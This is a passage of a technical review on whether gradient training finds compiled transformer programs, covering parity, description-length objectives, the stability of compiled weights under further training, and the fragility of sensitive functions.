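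Rules that the training set never exercises therefore can't explain the poor test scores of end-to-end training on SCAN. The same holds for the 40-layer parity network with shared weights and relative positions, because its training strings exercised all of Sequential (Relative).

The SCAN result depends on the unchecked assumption that the rules contain no unnecessary conditions. If a condition on the stack symbols or the next word never made a difference in the training set, a learner could drop it without training error and then make mistakes on the test set. The practical procedure would not reveal this, because it keeps or removes each rule as a whole. Checking would mean deleting the conditions one at a time from fewer than 2,000 rules and rerunning the program. Shaw and colleagues also did not train a network on traces from the addition or SCAN programs, so the predictions for these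 two tasks remain untested.

### Other programs that fit the same data

Minimality means that the data use every part of a given program. Data can meet this condition even if another program fits them equally well. On SCAN, another procedure clearly does, since even the shallowest networks fitted the training set. Traces exclude many such alternatives, because a procedure must also produce the same intermediate values to fit them.

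Whether inputs and outputs alone determine a function depends on how the learner chooses among the functions that fit. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) study an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. It receives the correct answers for all strings up to some length and returns the simplest function that fits them. They ask how large that length must be for the function to be correct on all longer strings too.

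A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. If the true function needs $c$ states and the learner picks the automaton with the fewest states that fits the data, all strings of up to $2c - 2$ symbols are enough to determine the function. Parity needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", so strings of up to two bits determine it.

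These are the same strings that did not determine whether the ALTA program needs its `done_left` condition. Without that condition, the program compares only the last two bits, which is also correct on every string of up to two bits. As an automaton, this faulty version needs four states because it must track both the last bit and the current answer. A learner that prefers fewer states therefore chooses parity over it, while the penalty on weights favours removing the condition.

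Other classes of functions need much longer strings. For C-RASP, a RASP-like language that can express everything a finite-precision transformer can, Chen and colleagues prove upper bounds for two restricted versions. With one layer, the sufficient length grows at most with the square of the precision $T$ of the function's parameters. With two layers and $K$ heads, the bound is $T^{O(K)}$, which grows exponentially with the number of heads. For context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as matching brackets, no computable bound exists.

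Chen and colleagues point out that gradient-based training may not behave like their ideal learner, and that even if it did, the required strings might be impractically long. Length is not the obstacle for parity, since the ALTA networks trained on strings of up to 20 bits. They still behaved roughly like a counter whose table stops at 20. An automaton that did the same would need more than 20 states.

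## Whether the training objective prefers the compiled solution

A learner that always picked the automaton with the fewest states would choose parity over a counter that stops at 20. Gradient descent has no such rule unless someone builds it into the objective, the number that training minimizes.

When training misses a known compiled solution, one can check whether the objective is responsible by comparing its value at the compiled weights with its value at the trained weights. If the trained weights score as well or better, the miss is a selection failure, because the objective does not favor the compiled solution and even a perfect optimizer might end up elsewhere. If the compiled weights score clearly better, the miss is an optimization failure, because the optimizer did not reach a solution that the objective favors.

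Ordinary loss fails to select the compiled solution for parity. In their 2025 work on description length, Shaw and colleagues trained a transformer from random weights on 100,000 strings of up to 20 bits. Its final cross-entropy was 25 bits for the whole training set, or 0.00025 bits per string, while the compiled network's was zero to the precision reported. Larger output weights can close such a gap without changing any answer. Ordinary loss therefore doesn't distinguish the sequential program from a counter that is correct up to 20 bits, and the starting weights and optimizer determine which one training reaches.

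### Measuring a network in bits

The usual way to break such a tie is to favour the simpler network, which requires a measure of simplicity. The Minimum Description Length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, measures it in bits. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the 100,000 strings, and Alice wants to send Bob the parities. Sending them one by one takes about 100,000 bits. She could instead send a network that predicts them, followed by whatever information Bob needs to correct its predictions. For a network $h$, inputs $X$ and answers $Y$, the total is

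$$L(h) = -\log_2 \alpha(h) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; h)$$

The first term is the length of the code for the network's weights. It depends on $\alpha$, a probability distribution over weights, called the prior, that Alice and Bob have agreed on in advance. The more probable the weights are under the prior, the shorter their code. The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy. A network that memorizes the answers makes the second term small but the first term large.

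Whether the objective prefers the compiled solution then depends on the choice of prior. Shaw and colleagues prove that for some priors, the lowest possible total on any dataset is within a constant of what any other code of this kind could achieve, in the limit of more transformer layers and longer inputs. The constant may be large compared with a real dataset, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training can reach the minimum.

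For gradient descent, the objective also has to be smooth. Shaw and colleagues replace each weight with a bell curve (a Gaussian) that has its own centre and width, and train both. The prior is a mixture of several bell curves, shared by a whole group of weights, and it is trained too. With $\beta$ for the distribution over the network's weights, the objective is

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[\beta \,\|\, \alpha\right] + \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \beta}\left[-\log_2 p(Y \mid X; h)\right]$$

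The KL divergence measures, in bits, how far the weights' distribution departs from the prior. A weight whose value doesn't matter can simply match the prior and cost nothing. A weight that needs an exact value is cheap if many others share that value. If all $N$ weights in a group are exact and a fraction $p_i$ of them has the $i$th value, the best prior brings their cost down to

$$-N \sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

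For 1,000 weights, of which 990 are 0 and ten are 1, this measure gives about 81 bits. Storing them as ordinary 32-bit numbers would take 32,000 bits. Compiled weights are mostly zeros with a few repeated values, so they need very few bits by this measure.

### Parity with a price on the weights

ALTA's original networks were not trainable, so Shaw and colleagues had to change them to compare compiled and random initializations. They reimplemented the transformer in a framework that computes gradients. Training a 42-layer network also required normalization, for which they chose tanh. It squeezes every number in the residual stream into the range from −1 to 1, and it worked at least as well as layer normalization.

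The compiler then had to produce weights that still worked after the squeezing. It now marked a variable's value with a 1 among −1s instead of a 1 among 0s, and scaled up the weights so that every result landed on one of the flat ends of the tanh curve, where small errors shrink. An ordinary ReLU replaced the clipped one, since the parity program has no numerical variables. The program ran from right to left because this network gives its answer at a marker in front of the string.

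Shaw and colleagues padded the compiled matrices with zeros to match the size of the trainable network, which had a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 hidden units. They turned each compiled weight into a distribution by placing a very narrow Gaussian around its value, and calculated the best prior directly from the few values the weights take.

| Start | Objective | Cost of the weights | Training cross-entropy | Up to 20 bits | 21 to 40 bits |
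|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | Not measured | 25 bits | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 bits | 240 bits | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 bits | 0 bits | 100% | 100% |

With the new objective, the selection failure becomes an optimization failure, because the compiled weights score more than 3,000 times better than the ones that training found. Only the compiled weights work on longer strings. The rise from 56.4% to 60.4% between the two random starts is based on one figure for each, with no measure of how much results vary between runs, so I would not count it as an improvement.

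The random start did even worse than the comparison with the compiled weights suggests. A network with every weight at zero, and a prior to match, would need no bits to describe its weights and 1 bit per answer, or about 100,000 bits in all. Training ended at 28 times that total. One likely cause is that, as Shaw and colleagues found, the network learned to fit the data only if every weight started with a narrow bell curve, and narrow curves around random values take many bits to describe. Replacing the Adam optimizer with plain stochastic gradient descent didn't help. It reduced the description of the weights only to 2.4 million bits, and its cross-entropy of 158,000 bits was worse than guessing.

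Part of the gap comes from the form of the weights, not from parity. A trained network that ran the sequential program with scattered, unrepeated weights would also score poorly on the objective. The experiment also leaves out the most interesting competitor, a compiled counter with a table that stops at 20. It would fit the training set perfectly with sparse, repetitive weights, but Shaw and colleagues don't report its score. The result therefore shows that the compiled program scores better on the objective than the networks that training found, but it may not be the best solution overall.

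### Copying four bits

To find out what goes wrong, Shaw and colleagues studied a much smaller problem, in which a two-layer MLP with 16 hidden units had to copy four bits from its input to its output. In their handwritten solution, each of four hidden units receives one input with a weight of 20 and passes it to one output with a weight of 20. All biases are −10, and all other weights are 0. An input of 1 gives a hidden value of $20 - 10 = 10$ and an output of $20 \times 10 - 10 = 190$, which a sigmoid converts to a probability of almost exactly 1. An input of 0 gives a hidden value of 0 and an output of −10, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of almost 0.

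They trained the network from random weights with different multipliers on the cost of the weights.

| Start | Multiplier | Cost of the weights | Cross-entropy | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 3 bits | 2,640 bits | 2,640 bits | 54% |
| Random | 0.01 | 224 bits | 112 bits | 337 bits | 100% |
| Random | 0.0001 | 298 bits | 51 bits | 349 bits | 100% |
| Handwritten | 0.1 | 99 bits | 0 bits | 99 bits | 100% |

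The best random start still needed more than three times as many bits as the handwritten solution, on a task with only 16 possible inputs. Neither depth nor a long chain of intermediate steps can explain this gap.

The handwritten prior has separate narrow peaks, but the trained prior had collapsed into a single broad one. This loses the main saving in code length, because a single broad peak gives no short code to a value that many weights share. The collapse may well sustain itself. As long as the weights are scattered, one broad peak describes them best, and under that peak, moving a weight to a shared value saves little. Shaw and colleagues call the collapse one potential cause of the failure. They didn't test whether preventing it would help, and they inspected the prior only in this small network, so the parity transformer may have failed for other reasons as well.

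### Perfect recurrent networks under different penalties

The more common penalties on weights are L1, which adds up their absolute values, and L2, which adds up their squares. Nur Lan, Roni Katzir and their collaborators have argued for years that these are the wrong penalties. Their evidence comes from recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next.

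Their version of description length writes every weight as a fraction and counts the bits needed for its sign, numerator and denominator. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits, while 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes 57. L1 penalizes 2/5 more because it is the larger number. A small weight with many digits can store a lot of information, which neither L1 nor L2 penalizes.

This measure isn't smooth, so gradient descent can't minimize it. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a large population of networks and keeps the ones with the lowest total. Starting from random networks and using 400 training examples, the algorithm found a network that adds binary numbers, and they proved it correct for every input. The best standard recurrent network trained by gradient descent on the same examples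 reached 79%. But the genetic algorithm could also add and remove units, so the comparison changes the objective, the optimizer and the architecture at once.

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) examined the training objective on its own. They built an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that handles strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It keeps a running count of a's minus b's and is correct at any length. They also trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best of these, trained on strings with at most 21 a's, was correct up to 72 a's and then began to accept strings with one b too few. They scored both networks, and slightly altered copies of each, under four objectives. These are the lowest scores among each network and its altered copies, with a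 multiplier of 0.1 for L1 and L2.

| Objective | Built by hand | Best trained |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Cross-entropy + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

On cross-entropy alone, the handmade and trained networks tie, as with parity. Adding L1 or L2 strongly favours the trained network, which counts imperfectly, and only description length favours the handmade one. L1 and L2 penalise the handmade network's weights of 127 and 254, which hold its gates fully open or shut to keep the count from leaking. The description-length result is also somewhat suspect, because Lan and colleagues chose 127 partly for its short code, whereas gradient descent produces weights with many digits whatever the network has learned. Even a trained network that counted perfectly would probably have scored worse than the handmade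 one.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested whether a search that starts at a perfect network stays there. On six artificial languages, they measured how far each final network's cross-entropy on test strings exceeded the theoretical optimum. In one experiment, a genetic algorithm could change the weights but not the architecture. On the three simplest languages, the final networks were within 1.3% of the optimum under every objective, but on the harder languages the results differed by objective.

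| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of nested brackets | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Nested sums of 1s | 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 21.3% |
| A tiny fragment of English | 0.8% | 12.7% | 39.3% | 38.4% |

The networks trained without a penalty got worse because these languages involve chance. A perfect network gives each possible next symbol its true probability, but the frequencies in a finite sample never match those probabilities exactly. A network can therefore lower its training loss by fitting the sample's random deviations, and training on the ordinary loss moves it away from the perfect solution. Parity has one right answer for every string, so there are no such deviations to fit, and the ordinary loss pushes a network neither toward the perfect solution nor away from it.

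Description length did not always keep the perfect network either. When the search could also change the architecture, it replaced the 579-bit network for nested brackets with one of 327 bits whose test score was 2.0% worse. The change saved 252 bits on the network and added only 9 bits to the encoding of the training data, so the objective favoured the imperfect network. With enough additional data, it would favour the perfect network again. On a small training set, description length may therefore favour a cruder program than the one a researcher has in mind. Four of the six perfect networks also came from earlier searches that used description length, which gave it an advantage in a test of whether it preserves them.

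Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent on the three simplest languages, with L1, L2 or no penalty. All the networks drifted from the perfect weights, but mostly not far. The largest change was for one type of nested brackets, where the cross-entropy gap grew from 0.8% to 5.0% with L1 and to 4.4% with L2. With L1, even the training loss rose on all three languages. These results are evidence that penalties can spoil a perfect network, but not that every reasonable setting would, because the runs used one random seed and one fairly strong multiplier. The cross-entropy gap also doesn't show whether a network has stopped counting or just gives slightly wrong probabilities.

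Abudy and colleagues conclude that the objective is the problem, and that optimizing it imperfectly can't fix it. This doesn't fully explain the parity transformer, where a much better objective made almost no difference. The genetic search that worked for recurrent networks isn't an obvious solution for transformers, because a single run used 252 processor cores for up to two days on networks that take only a few hundred bits to describe. Abudy and colleagues suggest that description length could benefit transformers in the same way, but they haven't tested this.

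### Seven rules against thirty-one

Many researchers think that training favours simple solutions even without an explicit penalty. One way to measure a program's simplicity in ALTA is to count its transition rules. The trained parity networks behaved more like the 31-rule counter than like the seven-rule sequential program. Shaw and colleagues conclude that transformers, at least in this setting, have no bias towards programs with few rules, and that the results fit better with a bias towards programs that need few layers.

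In a network whose layers have separate weights, the sequential program needs its own copy of the seven rules in every layer. For 20-bit strings that makes about 140 rules, so the counter is the shorter program there. The only clear evidence against rule count comes from the one network that could realistically have learned the sequential program, which has 40 shared layers and relative positions. Even that network resembles the counter only weakly.

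Rule count may also measure a resource that is scarce for a programmer but not for gradient descent. Each of these networks had 2,048 hidden units per layer, and 31 rules would occupy 1.5% of them. Saving 24 of those units gives no advantage in training unless the objective penalizes their use, and ordinary loss doesn't. A trained network also doesn't have to build its table one rule at a time. Finally, rule count leaves out attention heads, and the sequential program needs two while the counter needs one.

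Depth is a more plausible obstacle, and extra layers didn't help on SCAN, which is consistent with this. But the two parity programs also differ in how they combine results. The sequential one passes each result to the next step, so a single error spoils the answer, while the counter collects everything at once. Two tasks aren't enough to separate the effect of the number of layers from the effect of this chain's length. Depth also doesn't always prevent learning, since the looped networks of Fan and colleagues learned a step that they could repeat more than 40 times.

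The objectives described here penalize depth itself little or not at all. Cross-entropy depends only on the answers. Description length increases with extra layers when each has its own weights, but when the layers share weights, a second pass through the same layer adds nothing. Levin complexity, a related measure that also accounts for running time, adds only the logarithm of the number of steps. Running 40 layers instead of one would add a little over 5 bits, compared with the 870 bits needed to describe the compiled parity network. A bias strong enough to rule out the sequential program would have to come from the starting weights and the path that gradient descent takes from them.

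## What happens to compiled weights under further training

When gradient descent from random weights fails to find a compiled solution, it may never have come near it, so the failure doesn't show whether further training would preserve the solution. The direct way to find out is to load the compiled weights into a trainable network, train it on the usual examples with the usual loss, and test it again.

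If the network still solves the task after further training, the remaining problem is how to reach the solution from other starting weights. Otherwise, a better starting point can't help, because none is better than the compiled weights themselves. As with parity, the test has to include inputs outside the training range.

In a version of this experiment, gradient descent moved Abudy and colleagues' recurrent networks away from their perfect weights, but mostly not far. There is less evidence on transformers and related networks, and it is less favourable.

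### A logic task with a known solution

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied whether BERT, a widely used transformer encoder, can learn simple deduction. Each problem gives facts and if-then rules about a person called Alice, and BERT has to decide whether another statement follows. Suppose Alice is kind and young, and the rules are "If kind, then calm" and "If calm and young, then happy". Showing that Alice is happy takes two steps, because one first has to derive that she is calm. The problems used 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and up to six steps.

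Zhang and colleagues first set BERT's weights by hand so that the network runs forward chaining, an algorithm that repeatedly applies every rule whose conditions it has already proved. The first layer turns each rule into a vector with slots for three conditions and a conclusion. Each slot holds a code for the adjective and a number for its truth value. In every later layer, three attention heads, one per condition, find where that adjective appears as a conclusion and copy its truth value. The MLP adds the three values to get $s$ and computes the conclusion's new truth value:

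$$10\,\big[\max(0,\ s-2.3) - \max(0,\ s-2.4)\big]$$

A true condition contributes at least 0.8 to $s$, and a false one at most 0.2. If all three are true, $s$ is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If any is false, $s$ is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. The 12-layer network can take ten steps, and it solved every problem that needed ten or fewer.

They then trained BERT on problems generated in two ways. In the "rules first" method, they drew facts and rules at random and worked out what followed from them. In the "answers first" method, they decided which adjectives were true and then drew rules that fit. Either method can produce every possible problem, and they generated 560,000 problems with each for training, validation and testing.

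| Training problems | Test problems | No steps | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

Training on a mixture of both sets didn't solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the answers-first method, accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%.

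The trained network relied on statistical shortcuts. Adding a rule cannot make a provable statement unprovable, so statements are more likely to be provable when there are more rules. The answer was "true" for 92.7% of rules-first problems with 80 rules. After Zhang and colleagues resampled the training set so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer in problems with up to 80 rules, accuracy on six-step answers-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

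They argue that removing all such cues is infeasible. For example, the answer was "true" for 99.1% of problems with 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average rule length. Balancing this one combination would require generating at least 55.6 times as many problems.

Shortcuts in the data can't be the whole explanation. The hand-built network makes no errors on either set, while the trained network got 4.5% of the six-step problems wrong even when they came from its training distribution. The hand-built weights are more accurate on that distribution, but training did not find them.

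Training the hand-built weights further would show whether data full of shortcuts can pull a correct network towards those shortcuts. The 2022 paper reports no such run. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) says that Zhang and colleagues found the hand-built weights highly unstable, and that further training moved away from the correct solution. It gives no figures, so it is unclear how much accuracy the network lost or whether it ended up using the same shortcuts. I would treat this as a report that the experiment failed and not rely on it heavily.

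### Compiled graph algorithms

Saldyt and Kambhampati ran a similar test on graph attention networks. These networks keep a vector for each node of a graph and update all the vectors in repeated steps. In each step, a node takes a weighted average of information from its neighbours, and the network computes the weights much as a transformer computes attention.

The compiled networks implement breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting node, and Bellman-Ford, which finds shortest paths. These networks are perfect by construction. Further training used mini-batches, computing each step from a small random sample of the examples.

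In the two sets of runs, accuracy after further training averaged 80.77% and 82.04%, with standard deviations of 14.83 and 15.55 percentage points. The best runs ended at 97.66% and 100%. Further training therefore usually made an initially perfect network less accurate.

Saldyt and Kambhampati report that the outcome depended heavily on the order of the training data. This is consistent with the compiled weights lying in a narrow basin that the noise between batches can push the network out of. If the loss fell steeply away from the weights, training should leave them whatever the order, while in a wide basin it should rarely leave at all.

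Both averages are lower than those of networks that started from random weights, which reached 94.82% on breadth-first search and 86.59% on Bellman-Ford. The two tests may not be comparable, so the gap may not mean that starting at the solution is worse than starting at random. The random-start figures come from graphs larger than those in training, and the compiled networks use an extra bias matrix that ties them to one graph size. The paper doesn't state how many runs the stability figures cover.

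Saldyt and Kambhampati then plotted the loss around the compiled and the trained weights. For Bellman-Ford, the trained solution lay in a flatter region than the compiled one. For breadth-first search, the trained solution lay in an extremely flat region, unlike the compiled one. But the trained breadth-first search network implements a different procedure from the compiled algorithm, since its attention resembled the algorithm's only slightly in the first steps and then diverged.

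### Why the weights might move

The steepness of a minimum affects whether gradient descent can stay there. Suppose the loss for a single weight is $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, where $x$ is the weight's distance from the minimum and $h$ measures the steepness. With learning rate $\eta$, one step changes $x$ to $(1-\eta h)x$. If $h = 100$, a learning rate of 0.01 takes the weight to the minimum in one step. A learning rate of 0.03 multiplies $x$ by −2, so each step moves the weight to the other side of the minimum and twice as far away.

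Saldyt and Kambhampati attribute the instability partly to what they call the scalar bottleneck, in which individual numbers in the compiled network carry essential information. Their programs store a node's identity as one number. In a graph of 16 nodes, these numbers would be 1/16 apart, and a decoder with a large constant picks the nearest one.

One node is stored as 0.25 and its neighbour as 0.3125. With the paper's example constant of 1,000, a stored value of 0.28 still gives the right node a probability of 92%. Increasing that value by 0.01, to 0.29, gives the wrong node almost all the probability and raises the cross-entropy for that prediction to about 17.5.

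One-hot encodings, which ALTA uses for categorical variables, are more robust to weight changes because the values don't get closer together as their number grows. But each compiled rule still depends on a single hidden unit, so if training disturbs that unit, nothing else in the network can apply the rule.

The MLP in Zhang and colleagues' hand-built BERT is delicate for another reason, because its result is ten times a small difference between two units. With three true conditions at full strength, $s$ is 3 and the result is $10 \times (0.7 - 0.6) = 1$. If the first unit's bias moves from −2.3 to −2.35, the result falls to $10 \times (0.65 - 0.6) = 0.5$. A rule with two conditions at 0.5 and one at full strength then has $s = 2$ and fails. Training would normally correct a bias that causes errors, but here even small noise in the training steps can cause them.

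Part of this fragility comes from how the programmer scales the weights. The function $w_2 \max(0, w_1x)$ is the same with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ as with $w_1 = 100$ and $w_2 = 0.01$. Adding 0.01 to $w_2$ raises the output by 1% in the first case and doubles it in the second. A compiler could therefore write the same program in a form that withstands training better. Saldyt and Kambhampati hope that their stability results will help people design such compilers.

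Compiled attention raises a different difficulty, called saturation. When a head chooses between two positions whose scores differ by $g$, softmax gives the lower-scoring position the proportion

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}$$

When attention is split between two positions with a score gap of 10, the lower-scoring position receives a proportion $p$ of about 0.000045. The gradient that reaches the attention weights is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is how fast $p$ changes with the gap. This is 0.25 when the scores are equal and about 0.000045 at a gap of 10, some 5,500 times smaller. The constant that Zhang and colleagues give for their hand-built BERT implies a gap of more than 20, and the default gap in ALTA is 100.

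Almost no gradient therefore reaches the compiled attention weights, which makes the drift harder to repair. If the MLP begins to store a variable differently, the attention that reads the variable can't adapt. The lack of gradient can't be what starts the drift, since a weight with no gradient doesn't change under plain gradient descent.

Adam, which Saldyt and Kambhampati used, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a small gradient can still produce a normal step unless it is small compared with a stabilizing constant, typically $10^{-8}$. At a gap of 10, Adam could still move the attention weights at nearly full speed, so tiny gradients that are mostly noise would affect them. At ALTA's gap of 100, the gradient is far below the constant, so the weights would barely move.

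Training may also change weights that already give the right answers. Cross-entropy rewards more confidence than ALTA's compiled parity network has, so gradient descent changes every weight that can increase confidence, including those that implement the rules. Scaling up the output before training could avoid this. Without this step, a stability test may make the program look more fragile than it is.

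### Functions that depend on every bit

These causes depend on how the weights were written. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves a more general result. In any transformer of a certain kind, compiled or trained, small random changes to the weights ruin performance on long inputs if the answer depends on very many input bits.

The theorem uses average sensitivity, which is the average number of the $n$ input bits that change the answer when flipped. The proof that one layer can't compute parity at all lengths relies on the same measure. Average sensitivity is $n$ for parity, grows only like $\sqrt{n}$ for majority, and is 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

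To measure how fragile a transformer is, Hahn and Rofin add a random vector $\Delta$ of length $\rho$ to its weights $\theta$ and average the squared change in its output $T$:

$$S_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\lVert\Delta\rVert=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

For a transformer with $\ell$ layers, a residual stream of $d$ dimensions and answers of −1 or 1, they prove that

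$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\ S_{\rho,n}\ \ge\ \liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{as_n}{n}\ -\ \ell\, e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

where $as_n$ is the average sensitivity. The last term is tiny for a wide network. For parity the bound is therefore close to 1, which is the squared change that would result if the disturbed network answered 0 to every string. For majority and for the first bit, the bound is zero or below, so the theorem predicts no fragility.

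Attention averages over positions, so in a string of length $n$, changing one bit typically changes the average by only about $1/n$. To compute parity, the network has to amplify that small change enough to reverse the answer. Layer normalization can do this because it divides by the spread of the numbers in a vector, so a tiny spread gives a large result. With fixed weights, the amplification that parity needs keeps increasing with the length of the string. But the spread stays tiny only if the weights are finely balanced, and a random change to the weights destroys that balance.

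Any disturbance, however small, does damage on some long enough strings, but at a fixed length a small enough disturbance may do none. In Chiang and Cholak's parity network, a 2% error flips the answer when the string has 50 ones but shifts the lookup by only a tenth of a position when it has 5. The theorem gives no figure for strings of 20 or 40 bits.

It also rests on several other assumptions:

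- The network is an encoder with layer normalization, and its residual stream has more than 12 times as many dimensions as it has layers.
- The number of layers is fixed while the input length goes to infinity.
- The weights stay the same at every length, or at least remain bounded.
- The disturbance leaves the position encodings alone.

The fixed number of layers excludes Shaw and colleagues' sequential parity program, whose depth grows with the input, and the layer normalization requirement excludes ALTA's compiled networks in general.

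Hahn and Rofin write that letting the number of computation steps grow with the input overcomes the limitation. Their evidence comes from parity with a scratchpad. Each written step depends on only a few symbols, so its sensitivity stays bounded. In their experiment, the fragility remained low even at lengths around 300. They didn't test a network that repeats a layer internally.

There is still good reason to think such a network could be robust. Shaw and colleagues' 2025 parity network passes every result through the flat ends of a tanh curve. If a step computes $\tanh(10)$, the result is within about four billionths of 1, and if training lowers the input by 5%, $\tanh(9.5)$ is still within about eleven billionths of 1. The next step starts from an almost perfect value, so the error doesn't build up along the string. But the flat ends also block gradients, so a program protected this way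 would be hard for training to repair or find.

Hahn and Rofin checked the prediction for fixed-depth networks by training transformers on parity at lengths from 4 to 30. The solutions became steadily more fragile as the strings got longer. Solutions for majority and the first bit were far less fragile, and their fragility hardly increased with length. During training on 25-bit parity, fragility jumped just as the loss fell to zero, and it later declined but did not disappear.

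These networks had learned parity, although each was trained on a single length and the researchers discarded the runs that failed. Training can therefore reach a steep minimum and stay there. The theorem describes the loss around a solution, and Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that it doesn't cover how training proceeds. It most clearly implies that a fixed-depth parity network will fail on long enough strings if training leaves the weights even slightly off.

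### Many exact solutions to one task

The weights of a compiled network can change a lot without changing what it computes, because they are rarely the only ones that work. Some of this freedom comes from symmetries, such as reordering the hidden units. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that there can be much more freedom than symmetries provide.

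The task uses strings of brackets of several types, with a limit on how deeply the brackets can nest. The network reads the beginning of a string and predicts the next bracket. For example, "[()" can be followed by "]" but not by ")". The textbook algorithm keeps a stack of open brackets, and a transformer can imitate it by attending to the last bracket that is still open.

The theory assumes a two-layer transformer whose first layer has already worked out the type and depth of each bracket. Let $e(\cdot)$ be the vector that this layer produces, and let $M = W_K^T W_Q$ be the matrix that determines the second layer's attention scores. For every matching pair of an opening bracket $a$ and a closing bracket $b$, and for any two closing brackets $c$ and $c'$, the condition is

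$$\big(e(a) - e(b)\big)^T M \,\big(e(c) - e(c')\big) = 0$$

The difference between the attention scores of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same whichever closing bracket comes last in the input. The opening bracket then always gets a fixed multiple of its partner's attention, so the weights can give the two brackets values that cancel in the attention sum. In "[()", the inner pair cancels and only the "[" remains, so the MLP can predict "]".

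Wen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every network that predicts optimally at all lengths must satisfy this equation. The proof inserts more and more matching pairs into a string. These pairs don't change the correct prediction, so their effects must cancel. Otherwise they would eventually outweigh the rest of the string. They also prove that any attention satisfying the equation can be part of an optimal network if the MLP is large enough.

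Setting $M = 0$ satisfies the equation. The network then attends equally to every bracket, which does not resemble a stack. Since the equation is linear in $M$, its solutions form a continuous family that includes uniform attention and many other attention patterns.

Wen and colleagues found that attention patterns varied widely among trained networks with at least 97% accuracy, and that typical patterns did not match the stack. Networks whose attention came closer to satisfying the balance equation tended to generalize better. When they added a penalty for departing from the equation, the networks did better on longer strings.

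Someone who compiled the stack algorithm for this task and looked for it in trained networks would usually not find it, even in networks that generalize well. Distance from the compiled weights is therefore a poor measure of stability. Saldyt and Kambhampati's stability test measured accuracy instead, so its low scores reflect a loss of function.

Hahn and Rofin call the solutions for sensitive functions isolated. Solutions can be isolated in this sense and still form a continuous family, if some directions in weight space preserve the function and many more don't. For example, the line $x = y$ has infinitely many points, but almost every small random step in the plane from one of them leaves the line. Even a very sharp compiled solution has directions that preserve the function, because changing the query and key matrices in the right combination leaves the attention scores the same.

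### Circuits compiled into pretrained models

In 2026, researchers began to compile exact circuits into pretrained language models. Users routinely fine-tune these models, so a compiled circuit would be much more useful if it survived fine-tuning.

In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) train a small network to write children's stories one character at a time, with units that output only 0 or 1 and weights restricted to small whole numbers. They then compile it exactly into 40 layers added to the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B. They report no training after this step.

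The tests measure whether the compiled network matches the original and how much it disturbs the host model. In runs of 300 characters, the compiled network produced the same characters as a separate whole-number version. On 15 of 16 prompts, the enlarged model continued the text exactly as the original Qwen model did. The restrictions made the story network worse at predicting text than the one in an earlier compiled system, at 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894.

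*A CPU Inside an LLM* uses fine-tuning only as a baseline for its compiled arithmetic circuits. On six-digit arithmetic, the compiled circuits got 99.17% of the answers right in one model and 100% in another. Fine-tuning the same two models on 12,800 examples, by training a small set of added weights, gave 42.2% and 61.7%. These figures don't measure whether a compiled circuit would survive fine-tuning of the model that contains it.

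The outcome would probably depend on which weights the fine-tuning can change. The compiler gives the circuit its own dimensions of the residual stream, and the host's original weights have no connections to them. If fine-tuning only adjusts the host's original weights, it can't directly alter the circuit, though it could still change the circuit's inputs. If it adjusts every weight, it can connect the circuit to the host by changing the zero weights that separate them.

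## Why a random start may not lead to a sequential program

Ordinary training starts from random weights and adjusts them using only the loss. For a sequential program, the loss may give almost no guidance until nearly all the steps work.

### One correct step rarely changes the answer

The sequential parity program handles a 20-bit string in 19 steps, and the loss depends only on the result of the last one. Suppose that a half-trained network gets step $i$ right with probability $p_i$, independently of the other steps. Two mistakes cancel, so the final answer is right with probability

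$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{19}(2p_i - 1)$$

If step 7 is always right but some other step is right only half the time, one factor of the product is 0, and the final answer is also right only half the time. If every step is right 60% of the time, $P$ exceeds one half by about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, and making one step perfect raises this excess only to about $10^{-13}$. Even when every step is right 95% of the time, the final answer is right only 57% of the time. The credit problem is that improving one step barely lowers the loss, so gradient descent does little to preserve the improvement.

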